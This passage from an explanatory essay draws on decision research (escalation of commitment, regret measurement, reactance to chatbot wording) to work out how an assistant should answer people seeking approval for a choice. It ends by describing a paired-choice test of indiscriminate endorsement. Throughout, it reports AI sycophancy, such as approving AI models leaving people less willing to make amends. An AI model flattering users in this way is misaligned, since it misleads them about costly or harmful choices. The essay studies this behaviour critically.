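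Researchers disagree about why responsibility has this effect. In Staw's explanation, which resembles dissonance theory, people who chose a failing course keep going because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers the simpler explanation that people who choose an option usually liked it better from the start. In its two experiments, people who preferred the chosen course but had not made the first decision reinvested about as much as people who had made it. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility had no further effect.

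Later evidence does not settle the question. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which found that preferences had only a small effect, too weak to explain the effect of responsibility. The second and third card experiments also found that responsibility mattered after accounting for preferences. But the meta-analysis found no more escalation in studies where people made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned it to them, which is hard to explain if responsibility drives escalation.

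The disagreement affects how an assistant should interpret Nadia's persistence. She may want to go ahead because she can't bear to have been wrong, in which case her persistence is no evidence about the job. But if she is persisting because she has always wanted this kind of work, that is a reason to take the job, and the assistant should not treat it as a bias.

People may also persist because they dislike accepting a certain loss. In the third card experiment, they were more likely to keep betting when results were described as losses instead of gains. In the four studies in *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment*, people also escalated more when they had more reason to think they would regret withdrawing, whether or not they were responsible for the first decision. An assistant that warned Nadia she might regret giving up the job could therefore make it harder for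 her to withdraw.

### Setting a limit or a time to reconsider

One remedy is for people to decide in advance what would make them stop. Nadia could resolve, "If by Thursday night I haven't found a flat for less than 500 a month above what I pay now, then I will withdraw." Or she could plan to reconsider, rather than withdraw, if the search goes badly.

In an experiment by Marlone Henderson, Peter Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen (2007), people answered knowledge questions using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to switch strategies if they received disappointing feedback, and others planned to think about how their strategy had been going. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) reports that those who had planned to switch did so after a poor overall score, even if they had recently been improving. Those who had planned to think switched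 only if their recent results were also getting worse.

A fixed limit makes it easier to stop but can lead a person to ignore good news. If Nadia's new employer offered a housing allowance on Thursday afternoon, a rule based only on flats would lead her to the wrong decision. A planned review would let her consider the offer, but it would also give her another chance to talk herself into staying.

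Doerflinger and colleagues tested an even more general plan, which specified when to think but not what to think about. In their first experiment, 83 people did a version of Staw's task. Some first wrote three times, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" After bad news, people with this plan put less money into their original choice than the other three groups combined (d = 0.59). But the plan's effect did not differ reliably between good news and bad news. The plan may simply have made people less attached to their first choice, even when that choice was doing well.

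The next two experiments used the card game. In the first, with 63 students, people who planned to deliberate followed the odds more closely than people who planned to decide quickly and spontaneously. They also took longer to decide, especially when they were likely to lose. The second had 102 participants and added a group with no plan. This time, the plans applied whenever the game revealed a new card, whether or not the card was bad news.

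The statistical model for that experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that a typical player will keep betting. For someone with a 90 percent chance of losing, the figures are:

plan to deliberate: 3.65 − (3.39 × 0.9) ≈ 0.60

plan to be spontaneous: 3.59 − (2.86 × 0.9) ≈ 1.02

These correspond to probabilities of about 65 and 73 percent. The difference in how closely the two groups followed the odds was barely significant (p = 0.048). People with no plan behaved much like those who planned to be spontaneous. Planning to deliberate therefore helped, but most players in a nearly hopeless position would still have placed another bet.

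The game also showed every card on the screen, so new information was impossible to miss. Nadia already knows her rent and her raise, so she may not learn anything new that prompts her to compare them before Friday. A plan set for a specific time would be safer for her than one that depends on bad news.

### Having someone else review the choice

If responsibility makes people persist, it may help to have someone else review the choice. An assistant seems well placed to do this for Nadia, since it didn't make the decision to accept the job and has no pride at stake in the move.

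However, a reviewer who identifies with the person who chose can inherit the bias. In the three studies in *Vicarious entrapment* (2009), people put more money into someone else's failing investment when they had taken that person's perspective or when the two depended on each other. The studies tested people, so the result may not carry over to AI. But an assistant is not an outsider if it recommended the job earlier in the conversation, and it is less of one than it appears if it hears only Nadia's account and tries hard to see the move as she does.

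People can also review their own decisions as an outsider would. In a 2015 experiment by Frank Wieber and colleagues, groups played city councillors who repeatedly decided how much to spend on a new kindergarten. Doerflinger and colleagues report that groups escalated their commitment less if they had planned to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Nadia could ask herself whether she would take the job on Thursday if someone else had accepted it for her.

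*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that holding people accountable for how well they decide, rather than for how things turn out, reduced escalation. A 2021 replication attempt failed, even though the replicators followed the original materials closely and then tried again with stronger accountability. An assistant therefore has little reason to tell Nadia that she should be able to justify her reasoning, especially since it might make her more defensive.

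### Considering the opposite

Asking a person why she might be wrong, unlike asking her for both sides, leaves out the benefits that people tend to overrate once they have decided. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with firm views on the death penalty evidence for and against its value as a deterrent. They told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. These participants judged the evidence more evenly than those who were told only to be fair.

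In the test described earlier, thinking of arguments against their own answers also made people less overconfident about general knowledge. Neither experiment asked people to reconsider something they had done, and Nadia has more to lose by finding that she was wrong. An assistant could adapt the idea by asking, "If the job left you 3,000 a year better off instead of worse off, would you count that as a reason to take it?" If she would, she has a reason to count the 3,000 loss against it. Even this question might feel like a trap to someone who wanted comfort.

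Researchers cannot yet say which method works best. *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions* reviews experiments on many ways to reduce bias in decisions and notes a lack of studies comparing them.

### When a remedy goes too far

A person can also give up a good choice too early. In the card experiments, people who had not placed the early bets themselves, had not preferred them, or saw results described as gains were less likely to escalate, but they were also more likely to drop out of rounds worth playing. In a project description for DFG, a German research funder, Stefan Schulz-Hardt raises a similar concern that existing remedies may lead people to abandon projects that would have recovered from early setbacks.

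An assistant should therefore judge its reply by whether Nadia considered the relevant facts, not by whether she withdrew. She might reasonably pay 3,000 a year for work she has wanted since school. A reply that frightened her out of the job before she had considered whether it was worth that much to her would harm her as much as one that talked her into staying.

### One fact instead of a list

Nenkov and Gollwitzer's results suggest naming one specific problem, because people who had decided judged drawbacks realistically but thought of fewer of them. Three experiments by Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) also give some reason to think that people will listen. Contrary to a widely cited 1987 study, people who had received bad news about an earlier decision did not search for information in a biased way. Hart and colleagues did find a general preference for supporting information,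 but the results may differ because the tasks did. The three experiments don't show that people weigh bad news fairly after reading it.

A single fact also leaves less room for reinterpretation than a list does. If the assistant mentions the rent alongside a new start, better career prospects and the stress of moving, Nadia can decide that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks without working out whether her raise covers the extra rent. If the assistant says only that her rent will rise by 3,000 more than her pay, she has to accept that figure, dispute it or say why the job is worth it.

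However, choosing which fact to mention gives the assistant influence. If it mentions only the rent, it makes money seem like the main issue, and it could be wrong about that. It should pick a fact that could change a reasonable person's mind, comes from the figures Nadia gave, and isn't one she has already said she considered. None of the experiments in this section compared mentioning one fact with giving a balanced list, so this advice combines findings from several of them.

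### How people react to correction by a chatbot

An accurate point can backfire if it feels like an order, because people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose may want the forbidden option more. Psychologists call this reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how a chatbot's wording affects it. The 158 participants imagined that they intended to do something unwise or inconsiderate, such as buying a large television when they should be saving money. They told a chatbot their plan, and it corrected them in one of three styles.

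In the direct version, the chatbot said things like "You should not buy a new larger television." In the polite version, it made suggestions, such as asking whether the person had considered a lighter meal. In the third, it seemed to let a criticism slip out before correcting itself. Participants rated the chatbot's message on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | With slips |
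|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Attention and thought | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

Politeness reduced anger and made the advice seem more persuasive, but it did not make people stop and think significantly more. Some participants also found the polite chatbot boring. Even the direct version did not make people very angry on average, perhaps because they had no real stake in the television or the meal. Criticism of a job that Nadia has told everyone about could provoke a stronger reaction.

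The comparison also did not isolate the effect of politeness, because some polite messages gave a reason, such as a meal being healthier, while the direct ones only told people what to do. Cox and colleagues did not test a plain statement like one giving Nadia's figures, which would be neither an order nor a hint. They also did not measure what people did afterwards.

Telling the person that the decision is theirs may also help. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people made a direct request and then added that the listener was free to refuse. Listeners found this less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one, and they complied more often.

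The wording of such a statement matters for Nadia, though. "This was your decision" draws attention to her responsibility for what she has done, which made people in the card experiments more likely to persist. "What you do by Friday is up to you" leaves her just as free but is about what she can still change.

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing often ask permission before they give information, and an assistant could do the same by asking, "Can I mention one thing about the rent?" But Nadia might not answer before Friday, and she can't judge whether she wants the information until she knows how much it matters. If she can still change her choice and the cost is large, it is safer to give the figure in the same message and let her decide what to do with it. Asking first makes more sense once she can no longer act on the information.

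### Two replies to Nadia before Friday

A weak reply might sound thoughtful: "You made this decision, so only you can say whether it was right. Try listing the pros and cons of the new job. You should not ignore the financial side, but you may also regret it if you pull out now."

A better reply would be: "It makes sense to want some certainty after a decision this big. Had you compared the new rent with the raise before you accepted? Your rent will go up by 9,000 a year and your pay by 6,000, so you'd have 3,000 a year less, before tax. You can still withdraw until Friday, which would cost 500. You could look at the decision again on Thursday evening, as if someone else had accepted the job for you, and then choose whether to keep it."

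| Weak reply | Better reply | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for pros and cons | Compares two figures | Nenkov and Gollwitzer found that people who had decided expected more from the pros |
| "You should not ignore…" | Gives the facts without an instruction | Cox and colleagues found more anger at direct orders |
| Stresses that she made the decision | Leaves the next step to her | In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, people persisted more after their own bets |
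| Warns that she may regret withdrawing | States the fee and the deadline | In *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment*, expected regret about withdrawing increased escalation |
| Sets no time to reconsider | Suggests a review on Thursday as an outsider | Doerflinger and colleagues found that planning to deliberate made people follow the odds more closely |

In the better reply, the assistant asks whether she compared the figures before accepting, which gives her room to mention a reason she already had. Asking what makes the job worth 3,000 a year would be fair, but it would also encourage someone who has just decided to come up with benefits and overrate them. If she says she did compare the figures and wants the work anyway, the assistant can take her at her word and help her plan the move. Mentioning the rent again would tell her nothing new and could make her feel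 that the assistant was trying to decide for her.

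## What helps a person who regrets a choice?

Suppose Nadia lets Friday pass and moves. Three months later she writes, "I wish I'd never taken this job. Tell me it wasn't a mistake." She can no longer withdraw, but a reply can still affect how long she suffers over the choice and what she does next. Most of the evidence comes from medical patients, students choosing posters and people who had watched a distressing film. None of those studies tested an assistant's reply to someone who regretted a choice, so applying their findings to Nadia is an inference.

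### Regret and disappointment

Both regret and disappointment can follow a bad result. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of fertility decisions by women with cancer, distinguishes them by responsibility. A person regrets a choice when she thinks another one would have left her better off, and she often blames herself. Nadia may only be disappointed if her new office turns out to be noisy, but she is more likely to feel regret if she never compared the rent with the raise.

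*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) challenged the view that regret requires a free choice. It tested whether people also regret choices that circumstances forced on them against their intentions. If they do, telling Nadia "You had no choice" might not relieve her, even if it were true.

In *Regret in decision making* (2002), Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg set out decision justification theory, which divides regret into two parts. One comes from comparing the outcome with something better, and the other from blaming oneself for a poor choice. Either can occur without the other. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely may still feel awful about the decision. A parent whose child reacts badly to a recommended vaccine may wish the outcome had been different but still think the decision was justified.

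The theory explains why "You decided carefully with what you knew" is a different reply from "You chose right". Telling Nadia that she decided carefully addresses self-blame, and it can be true even if she is miserable in the new job. "You chose right" also implies that the old job would have been worse, which neither she nor the assistant knows. She may find that reply hard to believe when her next rent payment is due.

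Telling someone they chose carefully helps only if it is true. If Nadia compared the figures and decided the work was worth 3,000 a year, an assistant can remind her of that. If she never compared them, she knows it, and hearing that she was careful would suggest that the assistant wasn't listening. To acknowledge the mistake without exaggerating it, the assistant could say, "You overlooked the rent, and that was a real mistake. It doesn't mean everything about the decision was careless."

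Self-blame is also an unreliable sign of fault. *Decision Justification Theory in Depression* (2017) notes that depressed people blame themselves more than healthy people do. An assistant shouldn't judge whether Nadia decided well by how guilty or happy she feels.

Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret*, reports that people may feel less regret when they can see what the rejected option would have brought than when they have to guess. Nadia could ask a former colleague how things are at her old firm. She might hear that her team has been cut, but she might also hear that her replacement has just been promoted, so an assistant can suggest asking but shouldn't press her to do it.

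### Measuring regret

Medical researchers usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, in which people rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* explains that the scoring reverses the second and fourth answers, so that a higher number always means more regret. Here is how Nadia might answer.

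| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Neither agree nor disagree (3) | 3 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Agree (2) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| I would make the same choice again | Disagree (4) | 4 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree (4) | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| The decision was a wise one | Neither agree nor disagree (3) | 3 |

Her points add up to 16, an average of 3.2. To convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100, researchers subtract 1 and multiply by 25:

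(3.2 − 1) × 25 = 55

Researchers often treat any score above 25 as high, or as moderate to strong regret, but a person can exceed that threshold with mostly favourable answers. Someone who agreed with all three favourable statements and disagreed with both unfavourable ones, none of them strongly, would score exactly 25. One slightly less favourable answer would raise her score to 30.

Regret scores vary widely between groups of patients. Regret was low in *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, a study of a procedure for weak voices, and in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*. It was higher in *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*. The highest average came from *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*,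 a survey of 1,373 people in Canada about their most difficult decision.

| Patients | Average score | No regret | Score above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal fold injections | 10 | 61% | 15% |
| Primary care | 12 | 43% | 12% |
| Radiotherapy for head and neck cancer | 24 | 27% | 39% |
| Chronic pain, most difficult decision | 29 | 16% | 50% |

Most patients in the first three groups had little or no regret, but these figures don't show what score is normal for someone who has changed jobs. The pattern may also reflect how ill people were and how well treatment worked, since the scale mixes judgments about the decision with judgments about the result. A score of 55 would not show whether Nadia blames herself or is just having a hard time.

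Measured regret also depends on how the question is worded. The patients who had injections averaged about 15 points of regret on "I would make the same choice again" but only about 7 on "I regret the choice that was made." Some people seem unwilling to repeat a choice even though they don't quite regret it, so an assistant might learn more by asking Nadia what she would do differently than by asking whether she has regrets.

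The primary care study found more regret among patients who had been conflicted about the decision during the consultation. Doctors sometimes use decision aids, such as leaflets that compare treatments, to reduce that conflict. But the study does not show that reducing conflict would prevent regret, because it was descriptive and harder decisions could cause both.

### Being happier once a choice is final

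People generally like being able to change their minds, but they may be more satisfied when they can't. In a study reported in *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints that meant something to them and gave one up. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints during the next few days and told others the choice was final.

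Two or three days later, the students whose choice was final had moved further toward preferring the print they kept than the students who could still swap (p = 0.03). A similar difference remained after the chance to swap had expired, but it was only marginally significant. Other students, who were asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

The comparison involved only 25 students. It left out the one student who swapped her print, so it does not show how satisfied people are after changing their minds. Students also knew beforehand whether they could swap, so those who could not swap may have chosen more carefully.

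Gilbert and Ebert's next experiment removed that last problem. Students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third- and fourth-ranked posters. After choosing, they learned whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, they ranked all nine again. On average, the chosen poster rose 0.71 of a place among the 14 students who had to keep it and fell 0.07 of a place among the 15 who could exchange it (p = 0.05).

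This design also deals with much of the problem that Chen and Risen found in older research. Both groups chose before learning whether the choice was final, so any false spread should be about the same in each. But the experiment was so small that a few different rankings could have erased the result.

Later work supports the finding in part. In the three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013), final choices made people think more readily of the chosen option's good points and the rejected option's bad points. Reversible choices tended to do the opposite. But in a poster study by Shiner, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, only people who settle for a good enough option were happier with a final choice. People who look for the best possible option were happier when they could still change their choice.

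In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, a researcher who worked on such studies concludes that people should make decisions final as quickly as possible. That may be good advice about ski boots, the blog's example. If Nadia followed it before Friday, she would give up a chance to avoid losing 3,000 a year. The gain in satisfaction that researchers have measured is less than one place in a ranking of posters.

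### Tossing a coin about a job or a relationship

The economist Steven Levitt studied much larger decisions in *Heads or Tails* (2020). He set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds answered some questions and then tossed a virtual coin. One side meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and the other meant leaving things as they were. The study includes 22,511 tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

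Some people did what the coin told them. On important questions, those told to make a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made it after six months. This allowed Levitt to estimate what the change did to people who were undecided enough for a coin to sway them:

effect of changing = difference in happiness between heads and tails ÷ difference in the share who changed

For important questions, his estimate implies that average happiness at six months was about 0.24 points higher on a ten-point scale among people who got heads. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an increase of about 2.1 points for each person the coin caused to change. This effect is very large but imprecisely estimated, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points.

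The estimates for single questions are much less certain. Quitting a job appeared to add 5.2 points and ending a relationship 2.7. For moving house, which is closer to Nadia's case, the coin had almost no effect on whether people had moved by two months. Dividing by that near-zero effect produced an estimate of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of about 450, so the two-month results are no use for judging moves.

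Levitt's participants were also unusual. Most came through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many never answered the surveys. In an earlier version of the study, Levitt (2016) used reports from participants' friends to check who had not responded. At two months, about 86 percent of those who followed the coin answered the survey, compared with 80 percent of those who did not.

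The calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did. But the coin might also have given them an excuse. Levitt suggests that some people may have welcomed the coin because giving up control reduces regret. Under decision justification theory, a person who lets a coin decide has less reason to blame herself if things go badly.

Gilbert and Ebert's findings suggest another reason for caution. Someone who stays in a job can still quit later, but someone who has quit usually can't return, so people who left may have been happier partly because they had stopped comparing their options. Two months after the coin toss, people whom it had led to make an important change were already much more likely to think they had decided correctly, although their happiness had not yet reliably risen. They might have judged well, or they might have been rationalizing. Nobody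 has tested how far this explains Levitt's results.

Even if the results are sound, they come from people who were still undecided. They give an assistant some reason to tell someone in that position that she may be too cautious about change. They don't show that Nadia was right to move, because the coin tosses were random and didn't reflect practical details such as rent.

### How long to keep a choice open

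Both lines of research suggest that being able to reverse a choice can have drawbacks beyond the fee for doing so. While Nadia can still withdraw, she may keep noticing what is wrong with the new job. After the deadline, a remark such as "You can always go back" could keep her noticing those faults, especially if her old employer has already replaced her.

Leaving the question open is worth the drawbacks while she still has something to find out. Before Friday, she can compare the figures, ask about a housing allowance and look at flats. After that, she gains little by waiting, and deciding on Thursday evening might spare her a bad night.

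Thinking about regret before choosing may also help. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, people who did this were more satisfied afterwards than people who did not. In one experiment, their satisfaction averaged 4.64 without time pressure, compared with 3.83 for the others. Under time pressure the averages were 4.60 and 4.50, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically reliable. People also tend to persist with something that is failing when they expect to regret withdrawing, so an assistant should ask Nadia what she would regret about going and what she would regret about staying.

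### Comfort and a different view of the event

When someone regrets a choice, a listener can comfort her or help her see what happened differently. Nils and Rimé (2012) compared the two approaches in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*. They showed 89 people a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling, whom the researchers had secretly told how to respond.

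Some of these listeners were warm and sympathetic, and others stayed emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more hopeful view of the film, for instance by mentioning that the footage had helped close the cattle markets it showed. Participants watched the film again two days later.

| Average rating | Warm | Neutral | Hopeful view | No hopeful view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset right after talking (1 to 10) | 7.01 | 6.23 | 6.17 | 7.10 |
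| Upset after second viewing (1 to 10) | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 5.70 | 7.08 |
| Closeness to the listener right after talking (1 to 7) | 6.46 | 5.95 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

Warmth made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but also more upset by the film at first. None of these effects remained two days later. People who had talked to a warm listener still tended to say the conversation had helped them more, though the difference was marginally significant. A hopeful view reduced distress both at first and two days later. Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues with a similar result. People whose listener challenged their view of a film recovered better than people who had not talked, but people whose listener was merely supportive did not.

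A person's gratitude is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation will help her recover. Likewise, in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to the approving AI model than after talking to the neutral one, but this does not show that they recovered better from whatever was troubling them. Developers who judge comfort by ratings given right after a chat could easily conclude that people have recovered when they only feel relieved.

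In the film experiment, Nils and Rimé told every listener who offered a hopeful view, including the neutral ones, to insist that the participant's feelings were normal and legitimate. The successful replies therefore combined acknowledgement with new information, so the experiment does not show that an assistant should skip the comfort. The researchers also point out that people most want to talk soon after an upsetting event, when they are seldom ready to change their view of it. An assistant might start with Nadia's feelings and offer another view once she has said what hurts.

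Regret differs from distress at a film because the person may have caused the harm. A hopeful view of the film could rest entirely on facts about the world, but one of Nadia's move also has to address her own part in it. It could truthfully include what she has learned about budgeting, the skills she is gaining, and the end of her lease. "Everything happens for a reason" also offers a different view, but gives her no grounds for believing it.

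### Whether a kind illusion does good

When a choice can't be undone, an honest verdict may seem pointless. By this reasoning, Nadia can't get her old job back, so an assistant that lets her believe she chose well makes her happier without harming her. People already convince themselves that they chose well. Gilbert and Ebert compare this habit to an immune system that protects people from the emotional effects of poor results, and choice-supportive memory may provide some of the same relief.

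Their experiments are the best evidence for the argument here, because students whose choice was final came to like what they had. But they did so on their own, without anyone telling them they had chosen well. The results support leaving Nadia alone if she has made her peace with the move. They don't show that false praise from an assistant would produce the same contentment, or that it would last.

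The opposing argument is that regret teaches people. In *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, children chose between boxes containing prizes and chose again the next day. Most children who had felt regret and then switched boxes said they did so because the other box had the better prize. Those who had not felt regret seldom gave that reason unless the researchers first asked what they remembered. The researchers could not assign children to feel regret, though, so the children who felt it may also have been better at remembering or reasoning.

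People can also learn the wrong lesson from regret. In a card game in *Once bitten, twice shy*, the best move was to stop at a score of 18. After stopping there and getting a bad result, nearly half of the people in the regret condition took another card in the next round, while most people in the disappointment condition stopped again. The stronger a person's regret, the more likely she was to abandon a good strategy because it had failed once.

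To help Nadia learn from her regret, an assistant therefore has to help her find out what, if anything, she did wrong. Telling her "You chose right" doesn't do this. If the job failed because a sound company lost its main customer, she should not conclude that moving for work is always foolish. If she overlooked the rent, she should compare costs before signing another lease, and false reassurance would make that less likely.

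Regret can also lead people to repair harm. Nadia may not be able to undo her move, but she can still change how she treats her mother. If her mother felt abandoned, guilt may prompt Nadia to call her. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval from an AI model made people less willing to make amends.

A comforting illusion is easiest to justify when the choice can't be undone, nobody else was hurt, and no similar decision lies ahead. This might be true of someone who spent slightly too much on a final holiday with their dying mother. Even then, an assistant could be kind without being untruthful. If the person has said that their mother loved the holiday, it could say, "You gave her a week she loved."

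## Which reply suits which case, and how can an assistant be tested?

Nadia needs a different reply before Friday than after it, and a different one again if she is really asking about her mother. An assistant can sort most requests for approval by asking four questions in this order:

1. Is anyone in danger, or has the choice wronged someone?
2. Can the person still change the choice, and until when?
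3. Does the assistant know something important that the person seems to have missed?
4. What did the person ask for?

No experiment has tested this order, and the reasons for it are practical. Someone who writes "I stopped taking my heart tablets last week and I feel great. Good call?" needs to hear that stopping can be dangerous and that she should phone her doctor today, whatever reply she was hoping for. If the choice hurt another person, the assistant has heard only one side. Such cases also provide the most direct research evidence that approval does harm.

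What the person asked for comes last because it is the hardest of the four to work out. It should also affect the tone and length of a reply more than it affects whether she learns about a deadline. In one study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 228 people describe a personal situation and rate how much they would value different kinds of support. People asked about support from an AI system valued emotional support much less than people asked about support from someone close to them (d = 0.77), but the two groups valued practical information about equally. These people wanted advice, not approval, but the result gives an assistant little reason to offer comfort in place of facts.

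### Choices that are more open than they look

People can be wrong about whether they can still reverse a choice. Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), consumers who buy something at a distance, such as online, or away from the seller's premises generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. They pay only a few specified costs if they do.

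Many buyers may not know this. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) reports that unclear forms and inconsistent processes have often made the right to withdraw hard to use. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to display a withdrawal button. According to Mondaq's *EU Introduces Mandatory Withdrawal Button for Online Consumer Contracts*, lawmakers wanted the button to make the right better known and easier to use. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU that market to consumers there.

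The button rule does not cover certain hotel bookings, perishable or made-to-order goods, or contracts made in person, by email or by phone. But a phone order can still carry the 14-day right because it is a distance purchase, so a missing button doesn't prove that a sale is final. If someone says "It's too late now" about a purchase, an assistant can ask where and how they bought it before treating the choice as closed.

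The directive does not help Nadia, because it covers purchases and she has accepted a job. Her agreement with the employer sets her deadline, so an assistant could suggest that she reread it.

### What it is worth to mention the rent

Whether to mention a missed fact depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much the change would be worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rent figure would change Nadia's mind. In that case, suppose withdrawing would be worth 5,000 to her before she pays the fee of 500. On average, mentioning the rent is then worth:

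0.2 × (5,000 − 500) = 900

The assistant has to subtract the cost of unsettling her. If she would pay 100 to be spared a worried evening, 800 remains. The figure might also frighten her out of a job that she would have been glad to keep. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, and it would cost her 3,000 plus the fee, the value falls further:

800 − (0.05 × 3,500) = 625

These numbers are invented, and an assistant could only guess at the real ones, but rough guesses are enough. Leaving aside the risk of frightening her, a worry that counts as a loss of 100 is worth causing whenever the chance of changing her mind is above 100 ÷ 4,500, or about 2 percent. The chance would be close to zero if she had already said that she compared the figures. If she had overlooked only the price of a parking permit, too little would be at stake to justify worrying her.

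The calculation compares mentioning the rent with saying nothing about it. A plain yes could be worse than silence, because it might stop her from checking the figures herself. If there was a 10 percent chance that she would check them and the yes removed that chance, it would cost her 0.1 × 4,500 = 450 on average.

Now suppose that withdrawing costs 6,000 after Friday. Even if she would be 5,000 better off in her old job, going back would leave her 1,000 worse off, so the rent is no longer a reason to withdraw. Knowing the rent may still help her budget. If there is a 30 percent chance that it helps her find a flat costing 1,500 a year less, mentioning it is worth 450 in the first year. The assistant could wait until she starts looking at flats, when she can use the information.

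### Four cases

The table gives a poor and a better reply to four people who want to hear that they chose well.

| Case | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Open and doubtful.** Tom bought an exercise bike online for €1,400, and it arrived four days ago. He has €700 left and mentions that his rent of €900 is due before payday. | "Absolutely! It's a great investment in yourself." | "You have €700 and your rent is €900, so you'll be €200 short. If you bought the bike online in the EU, you can probably still return it within 14 days of delivery. Do you want help checking?" |
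| **Sound, with nerves.** Priya starts a nursing course on Monday and can't sleep. She compared three courses on fees, hours and travel before accepting. | "It's a big commitment. Are you sure you've thought about the workload?" | "It makes sense to be nervous. You compared three courses carefully, and nothing you've told me counts against the one you picked. What would make Monday morning easier?" |
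| **Closed and poor.** Marek sold his late grandmother's piano to the first dealer who made an offer, for €800. The dealer has since sold it for €3,000. | "You did the right thing. It's only money." | "That must sting, especially as it was hers. Taking the first offer probably cost you money. If you sell anything else of hers, a second quote would protect you." |
| **Harmed someone.** Leah told her parents that her sister was pregnant, after her sister had asked her to keep it secret. | "You did it out of love. She'll understand." | "I can see you were worried about her. She'd asked you to keep it private, though, so she may feel that you took the decision away from her. I've only heard your side. Have you talked to her since?" |

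The evidence is most direct for Leah's case. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to make amends after approval than after disapproval. But the better reply to Leah neither approves nor disapproves, and the experiment did not test a reply that only described the other person's likely feelings.

The finding closest to Tom's case is that car buyers backed out less often after reassurance, but the strength of that result is uncertain and no AI was involved. Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments support mentioning the shortfall, but their participants were weighing goals and tasks, not purchases. Anthropic cites praise for an expensive purchase as an example of an overconfident verdict, and the wording is almost the same as in the poor reply to Tom.

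The better reply to Priya endorses how she decided, because she has described the comparison she made. It then turns to Monday, as the many studies of if-then plans would suggest, although most of those experiments involved neither an assistant nor a request for approval. There is less evidence that questioning her decision would do harm, apart from the career-planning trial's correlation between pressure to decide and later doubt.

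The reply to Marek rests on the least direct evidence. The film experiment suggests that comfort works better when it comes with a new way of seeing the event, and the studies of children choosing prize boxes suggest that regret can improve the next choice. None of the participants had sold something they could not get back. The assistant could leave out the advice about a second quote if Marek has nothing else to sell.

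### Swapping the choice

Good replies to four cases are too few to show how an assistant usually behaves. To find out, a tester can write each case twice, with the same facts but the opposite choice. In one version Nadia has accepted the new job, and in the other she has turned it down and kept the old one. Both versions give the same pay and rent, and both end with "I did the right thing, didn't I?" The tester then sends the assistant many such pairs and counts how often it endorses each choice.

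Suppose independent judges agree that, given what each person says she wants, option A is better than option B in every pair. If the assistant endorses people who chose A 90 percent of the time and people who chose B 88 percent of the time, its approval is almost worthless as evidence. The likelihood ratio, which divides the first rate by the second, gives the size of the problem:

0.90 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.02

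When a person hears a yes, she can multiply her odds of having chosen well by this number. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 1.02 to 1, or a chance of about 50.6 percent. The table compares this assistant with two others.

| Assistant | Endorses the better choice | Endorses the worse choice | Likelihood ratio | Chance she chose well after a yes, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of nearly everything | 90% | 88% | 1.02 | 50.6% |
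| Distinguishes the choices | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Approves of almost nothing | 5% | 5% | 1 | 50% |

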